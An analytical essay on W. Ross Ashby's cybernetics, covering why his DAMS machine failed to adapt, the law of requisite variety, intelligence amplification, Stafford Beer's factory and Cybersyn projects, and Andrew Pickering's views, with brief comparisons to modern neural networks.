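Malapi-Nelson writes that Ashby watched DAMS for two years and that it behaved chaotically throughout, never reaching stability by itself. Ashby's index makes this hard to accept. According to the index, he changed the machine to give it *more* resting states, which suggests that it already had some, and another card concerns their number. Other entries deal with habituation in DAMS, the fading of a response when the same stimulus is repeated. Some of these entries may refer to calculations, so they don't prove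 what the machine did on any given day, but they do make it too strong to say that DAMS never stabilized.

The disagreement arises partly because success can mean either coming to rest or adapting. A machine that rests in a state that is bad for its essential variables has not adapted. The homeostat's relays changed its settings only when something was wrong, whereas a neon lamp in DAMS lit whenever its voltage was high enough, whether things were going well or badly. Ashby noticed in 1952 that the lamps' thresholds did not do the same job as the homeostat's relays. He returned several times to the question of how the essential variables should act on the network, and a later cross-reference under that question reads "there is no general solution".

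### Competing explanations

Pickering presents DAMS as Ashby's attempt to get past the homeostat's limits, which Ashby came to see had not worked. It fits Pickering's idea of an exceedingly complex system better than the homeostat does, because Ashby could not follow what it was doing. But Ashby did not treat this as a discovery about the world. His index shows him looking for dimensionless numbers and a few large-scale statistics that would obey simple laws, much as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure. DAMS also did not adapt as Ashby had hoped, so even someone content to let it run and judge it by its performance would have been disappointed.

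Malapi-Nelson sees the failure as a defeat for cybernetics as a whole. He argues that cyberneticians judged machines by their behaviour, and that DAMS forced Ashby to attend to structure instead. In the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby called for "ancillary regulations" to help a complex system adapt, and credited natural selection with supplying them. Malapi-Nelson takes this to mean that models based on behaviour alone fail beyond a certain complexity.

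Ashby came to think that a builder, or evolution, had to settle more of a system's structure in advance, though he had always required some. The first edition already specified how the parts of a multistable system must be joined, and it left the genes to provide the general rules.

Ashby's notes from 1956 and 1957 explain why DAMS failed. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956), he observed that a system correcting many reactions at once will drift towards a fixed percentage of correct ones and stay there. The more reactions are already right, the more likely it is that repairing a wrong one will spoil a right one.

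Some invented numbers show how severe this can be. Suppose that a new setting makes a reaction right one time in ten, and that each correction of a wrong reaction also resets two others at random. If a fraction *f* of all reactions is right, the average change in the number of right ones is

0.1 + 2(0.1 − *f*)

which is zero when *f* is 0.15. The machine gets stuck with 15 per cent of its reactions right, however long it runs. To get nearly all of them right, it could afford to reset a bystander only about once in every nine corrections.

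Ashby considered spacing the reactions out so that they would seldom overlap. He calculated that keeping *r* reactions apart in this way takes about *r*² places, and judged it too wasteful. By that rule, the 100 valves of DAMS had room for ten reactions at most, even if each reaction needed only one valve. He concluded that corrective feedback has to reach only the parts that caused the error. That requires information about which parts those are and a channel to carry it, and random wiring provides neither.

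Ashby also found that random wiring works against stability. If a machine has *S* possible states, and each leads to a next state picked at random from all *S*, then each state has a probability of 1/*S* of leading to itself and so being a resting state. The expected number of resting states is therefore *S* × 1/*S* = 1, whether the machine has a thousand states or 2¹⁰⁰. DAMS was less random than this because its lamps gave it some structure. But Ashby's conclusion that equilibria "must be specially fostered" conflicts with his earlier decision to join everything at random.

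Simpler explanations account for part of the failure. Ashby said the machine was too small, and he wrote on a late card that "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". He may have been admitting that he knew too little electronics, or remarking on designing without knowledge. Money may have mattered too, though Ashby doesn't mention it on any card in the DAMS index. More valves or a better engineer would have made DAMS easier to run, but the same undirected corrections would still have undone what a larger machine learned. Ashby noted in 1957 that other people were already building machines with discriminating feedback. One was the SNARC, built by Marvin Minsky, who later mocked the homeostat's memory.

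### Alexander, Kauffman and Wolfram

Pickering closes his chapter on Ashby with three later figures who worked on related problems. The architect Christopher Alexander has the most direct connection to Ashby. His 1964 book, *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, acknowledges the influence of *Design for a Brain*, as *Cybernetics and Design* (2021) points out. Alexander wanted designers to sort the requirements of a building or village into groups with few links between them, so that fixing one group would not spoil another.

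If the 100 parts fall into ten independent groups of ten, each group's search takes 2¹⁰ seconds on average, or about 17 minutes. All ten groups searching at once will finish in about 50 minutes, compared with 4 × 10²² years for the undivided machine. However, DAMS had to find the boundaries between groups by trial and error, whereas Alexander's designer can study the problem and draw them beforehand.

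The biologist Stuart Kauffman came closer to Ashby's approach of wiring a machine at random. The web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* names *Design for a Brain* as one inspiration for Kauffman's book *The Origins of Order*. Kauffman simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off according to randomly chosen rules. When each gene took inputs from only two others, the networks tended to settle into short, repeating cycles. Order can therefore arise without a detailed design if the connections are sparse enough, which supports Ashby's move away from fully connected machines. But this kind of order would not have been enough to make DAMS work, because a network can settle into a cycle without keeping its essential variables within limits.

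Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who wrote *A New Kind of Science* (2002), looked for complicated behaviour in cellular automata, the simple rule-following grids that Pickering often cites as unpredictable. Kauffman looked for the reverse, simple behaviour in complicated networks. Wolfram's link with Ashby is looser than Kauffman's and rests on a similarity between their problems. Ashby had met a version of Wolfram's problem when he could not follow the behaviour of ten valves, though he knew the type well and had wired them together himself.

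## What follows for machine intelligence and the control of complex systems?

While he was having trouble with DAMS, Ashby argued in print that a machine could solve problems too hard for its designer, provided the designer could state what would count as a solution. He also proved a limit on how well any regulator, living or mechanical, can regulate. Pickering is less interested in machines that outdo people. He takes from Ashby's work a way of getting along with systems that will keep surprising us, and he thinks this is what controlling them should mean.

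### The law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described the limit as a game between two players. D, the disturbance, picks a row of a table, and R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome, which R tries to make acceptable. For an animal, D is whatever threatens the essential variables, and the table is the environment, which determines the outcome of each combination.

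The law assumes only that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are 12 disturbances (rows) and 3 responses (columns). R picks one entry from each row. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so at most three of R's 12 picks can share it. The picks must therefore include at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes.

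For example, cold flasks may cool a water bath by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and the heater can add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. With the best choice of setting each time, the bath ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold. Other heater settings would shift these four outcomes up or down, but no set of three settings could produce fewer than four outcomes.

Variety is the number of distinguishable states, or its logarithm, and in logarithms the law becomes a subtraction:

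V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the bath, this is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby's slogan was "only variety can destroy variety".

The responses also have to depend on the disturbances. Ashby proved a second version of the law using entropy, H, which measures uncertainty:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) + H(response, given the disturbance) − H(response)

If R follows a fixed rule, the middle term on the right is zero and the limit is as low as it can be. If R ignores the disturbance, the last two terms cancel, so R's variety does not lower the limit. A heater that switched settings at random would leave the bath's temperature at least as uncertain as a heater that never changed. A regulator's capacity to carry information therefore limits how well it can regulate. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and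 one of fifty rudder positions every second. This is about 6.3 bits a second, which limits how much disturbance from gusts, traffic and shoals the crew can fully counteract.

No invention can get round the law of requisite variety, because the law concerns how entries can be arranged in a table and, as Ashby put it, "owes nothing to experiment". But it rules out less than people often suppose, because a controller can have less variety than the system it controls if more than one outcome is acceptable. If a bath can be up to four degrees too cold, for example, three heater settings are enough for 12 disturbances. Pickering's statement on The Santiago Boys that to control something, he needs as much variety as the system he is trying to control is therefore too strong.

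The environment can also help limit the number of different outcomes. If an outcome may appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number falls to 12/(3*k*), so with *k* = 4 a single outcome becomes possible. A tortoise's shell helps in this way by reducing many different blows to the same negligible disturbance. But having enough responses does not guarantee success, since some tables contain rows with no acceptable entry.

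Ashby was bolder when he applied the law to politics. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he left this to be tested later. The claim may be right about what one man could decide in person, but a dictator can also choose deputies who decide the rest.

### Selecting more than the designer does

Ashby thought that people could extend their intelligence by choosing a machine that makes further choices. His article "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" appeared in the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. TIME, in *Intelligence Amplifier*, explained the idea by comparing it to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies its driver's muscle power.

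In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby wrote that solving a problem is "largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection". Someone who fills in a word puzzle picks one of the possible arrangements of letters, and a child who names an object in an intelligence test picks one word out of the language. He argued that if a machine can increase a person's power of selection, it can therefore increase their intelligence.

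A thermostat amplifies its designer's selection in a small way. Suppose keeping a bath at the right temperature takes 100 corrections a day, each either up or down. Over a year, that is 36,500 bits of selection. If designing the thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat performs about 36 times as much selection in a year as went into its design.

Ashby proposed a machine for problems that nobody knows how to solve. It tries one possibility after another and stops when a stated condition holds. If only one of a safe's million combinations opens it, the designer needs to specify only that the door must be open. The machine then picks that combination out of the million, which is about 20 bits of selection. The homeostat worked the same way, with the 45-degree limit as its stated condition.

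The extra selection needs a source, just as a crane driver's extra power comes from coal. In the abstract of *What is an intelligent machine?* (reposted in 2018), Ashby wrote that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The machine at the safe gets its information from the lock with each failed attempt. Ashby's best evidence that amplification works was the brain, since genes build an organ that learns far more than they could have specified. This establishes that amplification is possible, but not that any particular search will finish in time to be useful.

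### Time and the stated condition

In the passage TIME quoted, Ashby said that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers." Such a sequence will also contain all the wrong answers, so the machine's value depends on how quickly it can search and how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

DAMS had already shown how long a blind search can take. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take about 10⁵⁷ centuries. Repeatedly asking which half of the remaining atoms includes the right one would take just over four minutes at one question a second. But halving needs a test that gives a correct answer about a whole group of possibilities, and a locked safe allows no such test. Hints can also help, as in the children's game "Hot or Cold?",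 another of Ashby's examples, where a blindfolded player learns after each move whether it brought them nearer the hidden object. The homeostat's relays gave no such hints.

A search is also much shorter if the problem can be divided into independent parts, which is why Ashby had wanted the parts of DAMS to be connected only some of the time. He thought we take such separation for granted. If everything affected everything else, he wrote, turning a page might change the lights and set the table moving, and regulation would be impossible. His hopes for controlling very large systems therefore depended on many parts of the world being unconnected, whereas Pickering emphasises how entangled the world is.

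More speed does not make up for a badly stated condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in a billion solves a problem, and that the machine's test passes every real solution but also one wrong candidate in a million. About 1,000 wrong candidates will pass for every right one, so the machine will almost certainly stop at a wrong one, and a faster machine would only reach it sooner. Ashby did not explain how to choose the condition, because he assumed throughout the book that someone outside the system had already fixed the goal.

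### Chess and the world's problems

Ashby had forecast machines beyond human powers several years before he published this argument. In 1949 the Australian magazine *Radio Science* printed his article "Design for an Electronic Brain", apparently a reprint of "Design for a Brain", the 1948 article in which he called the brain an acting machine. He used chess to compare two kinds of machine. A programmed computer, which he called a "slave-brain", would judge positions by criteria its designer had supplied. Ashby therefore thought its strategy could be no better than the designer's, and its thousandth game no better than its first.

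To learn chess, a perfected homeostat would need only a signal that it had made an illegal move or that the game had ended in mate. It would play very badly at first, then gradually drop the moves that lost. In the end, Ashby wrote, it could play with a depth of strategy "beyond that of the man who designed it". He returned to the question in a 1952 article, which the Estate of W. Ross Ashby lists as "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?".

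Ashby was wrong that a programmed machine could not outplay its designers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although none of the people who supplied its criteria for judging positions could have done so. It won by applying those criteria to some 200 million positions a second. Ashby's argument about amplification explains how this is possible, since the designers supplied a test and the search did most of the selecting. He was right, however, that a machine could teach itself to outplay its makers. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

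Ashby's larger forecast was that a machine would explore "regions of intellectual subtlety and complexity at present beyond the human powers". People might feed it statistics and scientific facts about the world's political and economic problems. It would produce a vast set of instructions, "rather meaningless to those who had to obey them", that would gradually resolve the difficulties. Pickering admires the mutual adjustment in Ashby's work between planners and the people they plan for, but in this forecast the people do all the adapting, and they can't check the plan because they don't understand it.

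Ashby also underestimated the work involved. He wrote that building a synthetic brain now required little more than time and labour, and that more units and some minor alterations would stop the homeostat from forgetting. DAMS had far more parts than the homeostat, but they did not solve the forgetting problem.

### Beer's factory

Pickering values adaptive machines because they act without first working out a description of the world. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, he calls digital computing "an enormous detour" through symbols. A programmer who wants to run a factory by computer has to represent the factory, calculate with the representation and turn the result back into action. Stafford Beer wanted to skip the representation. At a symposium in 1960, he said of the answer to a calculation, "What you do want is to use this answer."

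Beer was then planning a factory with an artificial brain at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods. One machine would condense data about the plant and its market, and another would turn decisions into instructions. Between them, a device like the homeostat would keep reorganising itself until the firm and its surroundings suited each other. Beer's team sorted the data into 19 categories and combined these into 12 daily measures, but they never built the brain, and the managers did its job instead.

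Beer hoped to find something in nature that already adapted and could serve as the brain. He fed water fleas iron filings so that he could influence them with magnets, but the iron they excreted filled the tank with tiny magnets and ruined the experiment. He then tried single-celled organisms that respond to light, and finally a whole pond.

The failure of these experiments complicates Pickering's contrast. He told The Santiago Boys that connecting the pond to the factory required a deep understanding of both, but an adaptive brain was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary. Beer, by his own account, had also not decided which essential variable the brain should protect, so the pond could have become stable while the firm went bankrupt.

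Beer's later work relied on people. His Viable System Model, a design for organisations whose levels negotiate with one another, was meant to reduce the variety in how a large group acts without imposing a hierarchy. If everyone acts freely, the group may never settle into any order, but if a few people at the top decide everything, they won't have enough responses for the situations the group faces.

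Beer got the chance to try this on a national scale in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn, a plan for managing Chile's economy. Pickering describes its control room as a place where people were supposed to revise models and exchange proposals, not simply issue orders. Beer's model also called for each production unit to have the same kind of structure as the whole. Information did flow from the units to Santiago, but as far as Pickering knows, the Chileans never gave the units that structure. The 1973 coup ended the project, so Cybersyn is better evidence of what Beer intended than of how well his kind of control works.

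### Police and swimmers

In his 2025 talk, Pickering complained that the Cybernetics Society had launched a series called *Badlands* with an event on policing the internet. The speakers relied on the law of requisite variety, and Pickering concluded from their talks that the police can never match the variety of the "bad actors" they pursue. The law supports his conclusion if each attack needs its own response, but not if one measure can stop many attacks. For example, repairing a flaw in a widely used program defeats every attack that depends on it. But the attackers can look for another flaw, so the police can't expect to stop them permanently.

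Pickering would rather see cybernetics give up the ambition to dominate. In the interview with The Santiago Boys, he compared his alternative to a swimmer who lets a river carry and surprise them. His book *Acting with the World* applies the idea to the environment. In the talk, he said the book follows people who try to find out "what the world wants to do" and act in step with it. His examples include flood and wildfire control, farming and shamanism.

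### Machines that people train

Pickering contrasts adaptive machines with programmed ones, but today's leading AI systems are trained. He admires a device that was also trained, made by Beer and his fellow cybernetician Gordon Pask. They grew metal threads between electrodes in a chemical cell and rewarded the growth they wanted. When they attached a microphone, they could train the cell to respond to different frequencies of sound. Pickering stressed to The Santiago Boys that they had encouraged the device to develop a sense that nobody had built into it. Neural networks are adaptive by that standard, so Pickering might group them with the adaptive machines.

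It does not adapt as the homeostat did, though. A neural network contains a large number of adjustable weights, and a training program changes each weight *w* by a rule such as

new *w* = old *w* − *s* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the measured error and *s* is a small step size. The derivative gives the direction in which to move the weight and how strongly the error depends on it. It is like a separate game of "Hot or Cold?" for every weight, whereas a homeostat unit that went past its limit jumped to a setting unrelated to the last. The derivatives also supply much of what Ashby decided DAMS had lacked, information about which parts caused an error. They do not fully cure forgetting, since training a network on a new task can still damage its performance on an old one.

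Trained systems can also use representations. AlphaZero looked ahead through possible moves before it chose one, and many language models now write out steps of reasoning before they answer. Pickering's contrast therefore combines two differences that need not occur together: whether a machine acquired its behaviour by adapting, and whether it represents the world when it acts. Many current systems also differ from the homeostat because their weights stay fixed while people use them. A language model can respond to new information in a conversation, but it does not rewire itself when something goes wrong.

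### When one failure is too many

Trial and error looks like a poor way to run anything in which a single failure is unacceptable, such as a nuclear reactor. If each trial carries a one per cent chance of disaster, 100 trials carry a 63 per cent chance. The homeostat also began trying new settings only after a magnet had moved outside its limits.

Ashby saw that this weakness affects every regulator that works from its own errors. The thermostat in a water bath cannot respond to a cold flask until the water cools. The steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it receives about what is disturbing the bath. According to *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a regulator can do better by responding to the threat itself, as a mouse does when it sees a cat and reaches its hole before the cat attacks.

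Judging by what he told The Santiago Boys, Pickering would reply that the alternative is dangerous too. He blames global warming and the extinction of species on people who act as if they were masters of the environment. This is a good reason to distrust a plan that leaves no room for surprise, but it does not make trial and error any safer.

A better reply is to confine trials to settings where failure does little harm. Pilots can crash in a simulator, and engineers can test a valve before they install it in a reactor. In the real system, operators can set the limit that triggers a change well short of disaster, as Ashby required for animals. People can then keep adapting without risking disaster on each attempt. But somebody has to know roughly where disaster begins, and the simulator has to resemble the real system, so this reply depends on the kind of representation that Pickering treats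 as secondary. It also fails for a system that can go from normal to ruinous in one step, because operators have no margin in which to learn.
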